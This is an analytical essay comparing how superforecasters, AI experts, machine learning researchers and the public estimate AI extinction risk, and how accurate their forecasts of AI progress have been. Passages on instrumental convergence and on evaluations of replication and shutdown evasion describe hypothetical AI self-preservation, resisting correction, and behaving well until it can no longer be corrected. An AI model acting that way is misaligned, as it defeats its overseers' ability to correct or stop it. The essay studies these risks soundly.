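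The gap is large, but much smaller than the one in FRI's experiment. Counting from 2024, the later date is about four times as far away as the earlier one (74 years against 18). Wording can evidently change researchers' answers severalfold, even when the answer is a date rather than a tiny fraction. AI Impacts lists inconsistency between question wordings as the first weakness of its survey. It adds that the answers vary so much that most respondents must be far off, although their combined estimate could still be good.

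### What superforecasters learn from practice

Superforecasters give smaller numbers than the other groups, and they have far more practice with probabilities. But forecasting tournaments have usually given them little reason to tell one small probability from another. Tournaments commonly use the Brier score, which is based on the square of the forecaster's error. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* compares it with a logarithmic score. If f is the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, then

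Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)², and logarithmic score = ln(f).

The best possible score is 0 under both rules. The worst is 2 for the Brier score and minus infinity for the logarithmic one.

| Forecast for an event | Brier score if it does not happen | Brier score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 1.62 | −2.3 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 1.96 | −4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000002 | 1.996 | −6.9 |
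| 0% | 0 | 2 | Minus infinity |

Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score, whether or not the event happens. Suppose a forecaster says 1% for a hundred events that each have a true chance of 0.1%. On average, this worsens her total score by about 0.016 points, less than the 0.02 points from saying 60% just once for an event with a true chance of 70%. A forecaster could therefore reach the top of a tournament while overestimating the chance of every rare event tenfold.

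The exact zeros in the XPT also suggest that superforecasters are sometimes careless about very small chances. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, between 3% and 6% of the forecasts on four extinction questions were exactly zero. Superforecasters gave at least two-thirds of the zeros on every question, although they were only about half of the participants. Nobody can justify a zero for an event that is merely very unlikely, so a low forecast isn't always carefully calibrated.

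Forecasters could still have learned from practice to tell 0.38% from 3%. If a hundred events each had a 3% chance, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened. At 0.38% each, that chance would be about 68%. A forecaster could notice the difference by looking back on a few hundred results, but telling 0.38% from 0.01% would take thousands of results. Morris says that FRI wants to test whether top forecasters can distinguish such small probabilities, using simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. Even if they can, that would not show that the skill carries over to an event without precedent.

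### How much of the gaps format could explain

Most groups gave their main estimates as percentages, so format can explain the gaps between groups only if it affected some more than others, which is quite possible. If the FRI employee is right that format affects the public most and superforecasters least, asking for percentages exaggerates the differences between those two groups.

Rounding can't explain the whole gap between the XPT's two groups. A participant who believed 0.38% but rounded to a whole number would have written 0% or 1%. Even 1% is only 2.6 times 0.38%, while the AI experts' median was about eight times 0.38%. The experts' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, so they were also willing to give small fractions. A general tendency to overestimate the probability of unlikely events could still have affected the experts more, but nobody has measured it.

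Machine learning researchers also gave percentages, but in a short survey and without the superforecasters' practice. Loose use of numbers, though not rounding alone, might turn a belief of 0.38% into an answer of 5%, so it could in principle explain the whole gap between the researchers' and superforecasters' medians in 2022 and 2023. It is a much less plausible explanation for the quarter of researchers who gave at least 25% in 2024. Comparisons between survey waves are safer because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, so format can't explain why the researchers' median rose from 5% to 10%.

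The public's position is the least certain. Elsey and Moss found a median of 15% for AI extinction by 2100, while FRI found 2%, although both teams used Prolific and asked for percentages. FRI surveyed only college graduates and had them rate several dangers, which may explain part of the difference. FRI's result is more comparable to the XPT because the questions were the same. It puts the public's estimate above the superforecasters' 0.38% and slightly below the AI experts' estimate, whereas Elsey and Moss's result is five times the experts' estimate. When FRI asked the same members of the public for odds and gave examples, their estimate was more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters'.

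## Which beliefs divide the groups?

The XPT's experts and superforecasters were still far apart after four months of debate, and wording and answer format can't fully explain the gap. To find out why, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk in April and May 2023 and asked them what would change their minds. They found no single event before 2030 that was likely to bring the two sides much closer. Both sides expected AI to outperform people at most intellectual work by 2100, but their estimates of when it would replace humans as the main force shaping the future were about 400 years apart.

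### How FRI set up the debate

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the 11 sceptics had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had given good reasons for it. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected each of them to put the chance above 10%. FRI found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project.

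The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Both sides then argued in an online forum for eight weeks. Every fortnight, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's position. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. FRI defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

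| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments contributed little even to this small convergence.

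Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many XPT participants were new to the arguments and needed more time to absorb them. FRI tested this by asking everyone at the end to list the best arguments on each side. The sceptics and the worried participants each summarised the other side's case in a way that closely matched that side's own summary. This is fairly good evidence that the two sides understood each other's arguments, although Rosenberg and colleagues accept that deeper understanding might take longer.

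Opponents in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said at least one side had changed its beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of them had run studies together, which gave them new evidence to react to, while FRI's participants had only arguments and the news.

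### The search for questions that would change minds

FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. Nearly all would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising questions and about an hour on each of four that were more fully developed.

For each question, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. FRI could then calculate their estimate of existential catastrophe if the event did not happen, because the average of the two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely each case is, must equal their overall estimate.

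Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%, gives an event a 35% chance, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it happened. If it doesn't happen, her estimate has to fall to (20% − 0.35 × 28%) ÷ 0.65, or about 15.7%. To be a useful crux, an event needs a reasonable chance both of happening and of not happening, and the outcome must have a large effect on the estimate.

The question with the most potential to narrow the gap was about METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

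| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, worried | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which FRI combined into about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability, FRI expected the gap to shrink by about 5%, to 21.5 points. (The rounded figures in the table give 21.7 points, a 4.6% reduction.) A positive finding would push the pair further apart. They would move closer only if nothing alarming turned up and Yael's estimate of the risk fell as a result.

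The effect is this small partly for a mathematical reason. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes 0.1%. Sceptics with estimates this low must therefore expect almost any single question to leave their estimates roughly unchanged. FRI also never asked how people would react to several surprises at once, so the 5% applies to single questions, not to everything people will have learned by 2030.

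Median answers to some of the other questions show how differently the two sides would react to the same news. Without any conditions, the two sides' medians were 0.1% and 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Chance, worried | Risk if it happens, sceptics | Risk if it happens, worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI can replicate and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| Specialists agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
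| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |

A theoretical solution to alignment would nearly end the worried participants' concern, but it would not reassure the sceptics, because they had never thought the problem was likely to kill everyone.

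Each side expected to learn most from people like itself. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the worried participants it was whether alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda, would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to be sensible than a sign of tribal loyalty, since someone whose judgement you trust has probably changed their mind for a reason.

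Some popular topics were nearly irrelevant. The median participant on either side would not have changed their estimate after learning whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, or whether the US government would require tests before companies release AI systems.

### What both sides expected in the long run

Both the sceptics and the worried participants expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would happen afterwards. Asked when AI would displace humans as the primary force that determines the future, the median worried participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

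This also helps explain why the two sides gave similar chances of a very bad outcome over the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried participants. The worried participants placed most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period. A 30% risk spread evenly over a thousand years would come to about 2.7% by 2100. That is over 20 times the 0.12% chance the sceptics gave to an existential catastrophe by then, so they must also have expected the danger to come late or mostly to take forms other than extinction and collapse.

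The dates 2045 and 2450 may exaggerate the disagreement. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project asked whether AI would count as the primary force if people chose to follow AI advisers that served their interests. A participant who answered yes could give an early date without expecting a bad outcome.

FRI traces some of the remaining disagreement to habits of thought that have little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and expected a species to be in danger whenever something much more intelligent appears. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

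### Tools and agents

A similar division exists among AI researchers who have never taken part in a forecasting tournament. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. He e-mailed 1,090 people, mainly people who had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. He asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements instead of giving probabilities. He drew the statements from objections that researchers had raised in earlier interviews.

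The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These are tendencies rather than strict divisions. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match.

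| Average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
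| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers and academics gave fairly similar answers about whether AI would develop such drives. They differed far more about whether people could switch it off, which suggests that they disagree more about controlling AI than about its nature. But the sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and their averages appear to be based on only seven people.

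Field also asked whether people had heard of the ideas behind worries about AI risk. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. People who knew the term better were less likely to say that others overstate catastrophic risks.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between familiarity and people's answers was only −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation. The link could also exist even if learning safety terms changed nobody's mind, because safety researchers know the terms from their jobs and people who already worry are more likely to read about the subject.

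His survey included a small test of this explanation, which randomly gave respondents one of four texts and then asked for their opinions again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article on AI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people were left by then, about 22 for each text, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. FRI's sceptics are stronger evidence against the explanation, since they could summarise the worried case well and still put the risk near 0.1%.

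### Company and university researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research. The worry is that such a system could design a better successor, which would design a still better one, until AI was improving without human help and too fast for people to follow. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

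Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, and nine were at universities. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome.

Each side had an explanation for the other's view. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched arguments against expecting rapid progress fail every couple of years. Current company researchers said that their leaders encouraged talk of such scenarios, while academics described a culture in which people value criticism, remember decades of broken promises about AI, and might call someone who raised the subject a crackpot. The more sceptical participants replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they need to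 impress investors. Strong believers in rapid progress are also more likely to leave universities for these companies, so the split may have existed before anyone saw an unreleased model.

The split had exceptions on both sides. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual change. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, and 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

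Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the final 25 participants through their own networks and other participants' suggestions. Because the sample wasn't random, the proportions may not hold for either group as a whole. The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. They also don't provide extinction estimates, and someone could expect an intelligence explosion and still think people will survive it.

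### How soon and how fast AI will surpass people

People who expect a fast transition point out that human researchers' time is one of the main limits on AI progress. If AI could do their work, companies could run many copies day and night, and each improvement would speed up the next. For this to start, AI would only need to be good at writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Society might then have months to adapt, rather than the decades it had with earlier technologies.

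The best reply is that research depends on more than thinking time. Eleven of the 25 interviewees mentioned limited computing power, since even a brilliant idea has to be tested experimentally, and 15 distinguished between carrying out research and having ideas worth pursuing. One PhD student said that even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the few excellent ideas from many mediocre ones, so AI may have few reliable examples to learn from. FRI's sceptics argued that power over the physical world requires machines and factories, and that many tasks would still need people long after AI had mastered most others.

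The speed of AI progress clearly affects risk estimates. LEAP's experts gave a median of 10% for catastrophe by 2100 in the rapid scenario and 2% in the slow one. But speed can't explain the whole disagreement. In FRI's study, the median sceptic gave a 2% probability of explosive economic growth, meaning at least one year of growth above 15% before 2070, and the median worried participant gave 43%. When both sides had to assume that this growth would happen, the sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe rose only to 0.5%, while the worried participants' was 26%, about 50 times as high.

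### Whether AI will pursue goals of its own

Instrumental convergence is the main theoretical reason to expect AI to be dangerous. A system will be better able to achieve almost any goal if nobody switches it off and it has more money, computers and influence. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system's goals will match what its makers intended. If they differ even somewhat, the system has a reason to resist correction, even if it doesn't hate people or have feelings at all.

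The argument doesn't depend on malice, so one sceptic's answer that AI is just as likely to be benevolent as malevolent doesn't address it. A better objection is that the theory describes a system that pursues its goal single-mindedly, whereas developers train real systems to be useful and can discard those that behave badly. A model might have a slight tendency to preserve itself and still let its developers shut it down whenever they wanted. Only a strong tendency would be dangerous, and the theory doesn't predict how strong it will be.

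The sceptics wanted to see AI models develop these common sub-goals outside a thought experiment, but laboratory examples would not have been enough. FRI asked what people would conclude if there were at least four peer-reviewed examples by 2030, and the median participant on each side would not have changed their estimate. One worried participant thought such examples were easy to produce, and a sceptic thought they would only stop people from trusting AI to act on its own. But a real ability to replicate and avoid shutdown would have raised the sceptics' median estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

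### Whether warnings would lead to a response in time

The sceptics expected AI to cause visible harm long before it could threaten everyone. They thought people would then restrict it, as with other dangerous technologies, and that imperfect safeguards might be good enough if developers kept improving them. The worried participants had some sympathy for this view, since three of them lowered their estimates when governments started to pay attention.

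Pessimists argue that a company or country that slows down may lose to one that doesn't. The more valuable AI becomes, the more developers will give up by slowing down, so the pressure to continue could be greatest when the danger is highest. Regulators may also be too slow. In 17 of the 25 interviews, researchers raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. A capable system with the goal of avoiding correction would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer correct it, so there might be no useful warning.

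The worried participants expected much more regulation than the sceptics did. Their median was an 80% chance that the US government would require testing before deployment by 2030, compared with 10% for the sceptics. They evidently thought that governments would act but wouldn't do enough. The sceptics' confidence can't have come mainly from expecting new laws in the next few years, and probably came more from believing that the danger was remote.

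The worried group's answers differed on whether a disaster caused by AI would raise or lower the risk of existential catastrophe. When FRI gave participants about ten minutes to consider two AI-caused events that killed large and increasing numbers of people by 2030, the group's median estimate of that risk rose to 37%. On a similar question that they had an hour to consider, it fell to 17%. Such events would show that AI was more dangerous than people had thought, but they could also frighten governments into acting, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

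### How hard it is to kill everyone

Sceptics argue that extinction would require a long chain of events. Someone would have to build a capable enough system, the system would have to have harmful goals, safeguards would have to fail, and the system would have to reach people in every remote settlement before anyone stopped it. If there are five such steps, and each has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

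That calculation is valid only if 30% is the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened. A system able to defeat every safeguard would probably also be good at killing people. If the first step has a 30% chance and each of the other four has a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or about 7%. One worried participant made the opposite argument, that survival requires many things to go right. If many companies build dangerous systems over many years, people have to control all of them.

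The worried side also argues that even remote settlements might not survive an AI that controlled the world's resources. Humans wiped out many other species without planning to, by hunting them or taking over their land, and such an AI might do the same to people. The comparison has limits, since many species have survived alongside humans. One worried participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often extinctions followed the arrival of humans.

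FRI asked both sides how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the worried participants. Comparing these figures with the final estimates for existential catastrophe shows roughly how much the difficulty of killing the survivors affects each side's estimates.

| | Sceptics | Worried participants | Ratio |
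|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Second figure as a share of the first | 12% | 63% | 5 |

The two sides' estimates of how likely a disaster on this scale is differ by a factor of 32. Their estimates of whether such a disaster would cause human extinction differ by a factor of only about five, so more detailed arguments about survival in bunkers or on isolated islands would leave most of the gap.

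### How much past predictions of doom should count

People have often predicted the end of the world and been wrong. One sceptic in FRI's project compared AI risk to Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. A worried participant, asked for the best arguments for the sceptics' view, wrote that long chains of reasoning about vague concepts such as intelligence are often wrong. These past errors are a good reason not to accept an alarming argument just because it is hard to refute.

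The record of failed predictions is a weaker reason for an extremely low estimate. If people have made 100 serious predictions of human extinction and all have failed, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives the next prediction a chance of 1 ÷ (100 + 2), or about 1%, of being correct. It would take about 830 failures to bring that down to the sceptics' 0.12%. Even this calculation gives the record too much weight, because nobody would have been left to record a correct prediction.

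The result also depends on which predictions belong on the list. A religious prophecy has little in common with a warning from the engineers who build a technology, and Y2K is a weak example for the sceptics because programmers spent years fixing the problem beforehand. Counting the times a new technology gave one group overwhelming power over another, or the species that disappeared after humans arrived, would give a much higher starting estimate. Another worried participant argued that when different comparisons give such different numbers, nobody should start with great confidence in any of them. This argument counts equally against an estimate of one in a million and against near certainty of doom.

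## Which groups have forecast AI accurately so far?

Some forecasts about AI can already be checked, unlike forecasts for 2100. In the XPT, experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, but both groups greatly underestimated it. Across all topics, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest.

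### The XPT's short-range questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The total presumably counts each date as a separate question. FRI compared superforecasters with experts answering in their own fields, and compared both groups with educated members of the public and two simple rules. One rule assumes nothing will change, and the other extends the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

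| Measure | What it tests | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times as much probability on every measure. If the four results were independent, the product of their ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, because the same improvement in language models contributed to all of them. Treating them as a single surprise reduces that to between two and four to one.

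Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. These were different experts from those who forecast AI, but in both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. The AI experts may therefore have done better partly because experts tend to be optimistic about their own technology, and AI happened to improve even faster than they expected.

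Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the median participant and one at the 57th percentile. The difference was not statistically significant, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes it as parity. Both groups did much better than the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

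Individual participants did not beat either simple rule. FRI attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change works well for such questions, but it would have ruled out an olympiad gold medal. A forecaster can therefore score well on average but fail to foresee the few large changes that matter most for AI risk.

Participants also seem to have underestimated how fast spending on AI training would grow. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6.4–11% a year and experts from all fields by 5.7–19.5%, while Epoch's range was 34–91.4%. Because Epoch's figures are estimates, this comparison is weaker evidence than the resolved questions.

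### Newer forecasts from LEAP

LEAP's experts have continued to underestimate AI on at least one measure. In late 2025, FRI asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

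This is less dramatic than it sounds because the test had only 15 problems, as a commenter on the article pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four leading models before it had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, luck matters a lot. A model able to solve a fifth of all such problems would get at least five out of 15 about one time in six. The experts were too cautious, but a single score on this test can't show by how much.

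On 20 April 2026, FRI opened a survey that asked about METR's 80% time horizon. This is the longest software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI model completes with 80% reliability. The best model's time horizon was then 1.5 hours.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | When AI will manage 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
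| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and was 18 minutes short of the experts'. The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months, and it had doubled by the time METR published its next result. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few respondents may have seen the news before they answered.

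Superforecasters were slightly more optimistic about AI's abilities than experts on this measure, and they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner. But in the survey that included LiveCodeBench Pro, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups usually gave similar forecasts, and that experts tended to expect more progress when they differed. Still, the wide gap between the groups' forecasts for AI benchmarks in 2022 is a poor guide to what superforecasters expect now.

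### Machine learning researchers' dates

Machine learning researchers' forecasts are harder to grade because the best-known dates from the AI Impacts surveys are still decades away. The main evidence is how much those dates have changed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116. Both dates moved closer again in the 2024 survey.

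Repeated revisions in the same direction can suggest that forecasters are reacting too slowly. Two such revisions are weak evidence of this, since two random changes would go the same way half the time. The size of the changes is more revealing, because a median that moved by 48 years in about a year contained very little information about when the event would happen.

One of the researchers' more specific forecasts may also have been far too slow. If mathematicians judge some of OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts good enough for the top journals, AI will have taken three years to reach a standard that the researchers expected to take 22. The researchers could still be right about extinction despite mistakes like these, but their technical knowledge has not made them reliable judges of how fast AI advances.

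### People who expected fast progress

Forecasters who expected AI to advance quickly have been more accurate about benchmarks, though not about everything. Around the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the 421 responses.

The AI Digest's forecasters were more worried than the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of researchers gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Half of the forecasters expected those machines by 2030.

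| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
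| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but even this group expected too little progress on Cybench. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath to 71.7% and 24%, so some forecasters had more information than others about those two benchmarks.

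Their forecasts of AI's effects on the world were less accurate. They underestimated the companies' revenue by nearly half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that even if they had started from the correct figure and expected revenue to triple, they would have forecast only about $19 billion. They also overestimated, by a factor of about three, how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem.

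The survey also included questions about OpenAI's risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the rating for models' ability to act autonomously would do the same. Both rose. The forecasters gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but it did too. These questions are closer to danger than a mathematics test is, but they measure OpenAI's assessment of what its models could help someone do rather than any harm that occurred.

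The AI Digest's forecasters were not necessarily more skilled than the XPT's. The two groups answered different questions, and the AI Digest's forecasters looked only one year ahead, while the XPT's participants had to look almost three years ahead and finished a month before ChatGPT appeared. Within the AI Digest's group, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

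Other forecasters have overestimated the pace of AI progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measures it could quantify had been about 65% as fast as predicted. If that pace continued, a development the scenario placed two years away would take about three.

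That is a much smaller error than giving the olympiad result a 2.3% chance, but the authors were forecasting only a few months ahead and graded their own work. A good result for 2025 also does little to confirm the rest of the scenario. Its most alarming events come later and depend on AI greatly accelerating its own development, so the authors could be wrong about everything that follows even if their forecasts of benchmark scores were nearly right.

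Company leaders' predictions are often too vague to grade. In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. If he meant code by all the world's programmers, he was plainly wrong by September. But he did not specify whose code he meant or how to count code that a person asks for, checks and rewrites, so a defender could say that the prediction came true at some companies. Sarma and colleagues report that some company leaders expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years of early 2026. It is too early to grade those predictions.

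### What errors about capability imply for extinction

Superforecasters underestimated AI's abilities in 2022, so it's tempting to conclude that they also underestimated its danger. Their answers to FRI's follow-up survey show how much difference a correction might make. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.225% overall and 1% if AGI arrived by then. For these figures to fit together, the risk without AGI must be about 0.11%:

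0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × 0.11% ≈ 0.225%.

If recent progress convinced the superforecasters to raise the chance of AGI to 80%, their overall estimate would become 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.11%, or about 0.8%. If they were certain that AGI would arrive, it would reach 1%, half of the 2% that the AI experts in the same survey gave without assuming AGI. Medians don't have to combine exactly like this, but the calculation shows that correcting only their forecast of AI capability would not make the superforecasters pessimistic.

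But the same assumption could have caused both low estimates. The sceptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration, most of them superforecasters, assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Someone who assumes this would expect benchmark scores to rise slowly and people to have plenty of time to notice and fix a dangerous system. The olympiad result is evidence against that assumption, so it should weaken confidence in the 1% as well as the 13%.

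On the other hand, AI reached these milestones without causing a catastrophe. Anyone who had expected a system that could win an olympiad gold medal to be capable of killing everyone should now be less worried. This doesn't count much against the XPT's experts, because they gave extinction by 2030 a chance of only 0.02%. Both groups expected humanity to survive until 2026.

FRI also tested whether better forecasters held different views about extinction. It divided the XPT's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The test could have missed a weak link, because chance would often produce a correlation of up to 0.15 in either direction even with answers from all 169 participants. Each person's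 accuracy score was also imprecise, since it depended on a few dozen questions at most. The test would probably have detected a strong link, which would have been the best reason to prefer one side.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so FRI used reciprocal scoring as a substitute for accuracy. This method rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. The idea is that if the others think carefully, the best way to predict their answers is to think carefully about the question yourself.

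The Forecasting Research Institute reported that people who did better on this measure gave lower estimates for every source of risk. The best predictors also disagreed less with one another. Among the top fifth, the AI experts' median for AI extinction by 2100 was less than three times the superforecasters', compared with eight times in the tournament as a whole. Figures from Hadshar show the same narrowing for a catastrophe by 2100, where the best predictors' medians were 1.82% and 3%. But for extinction by 2050, the experts' estimate was still 40 times the superforecasters'. The top fifth included 16 superforecasters and only five experts, so one or two people could change these ratios considerably.

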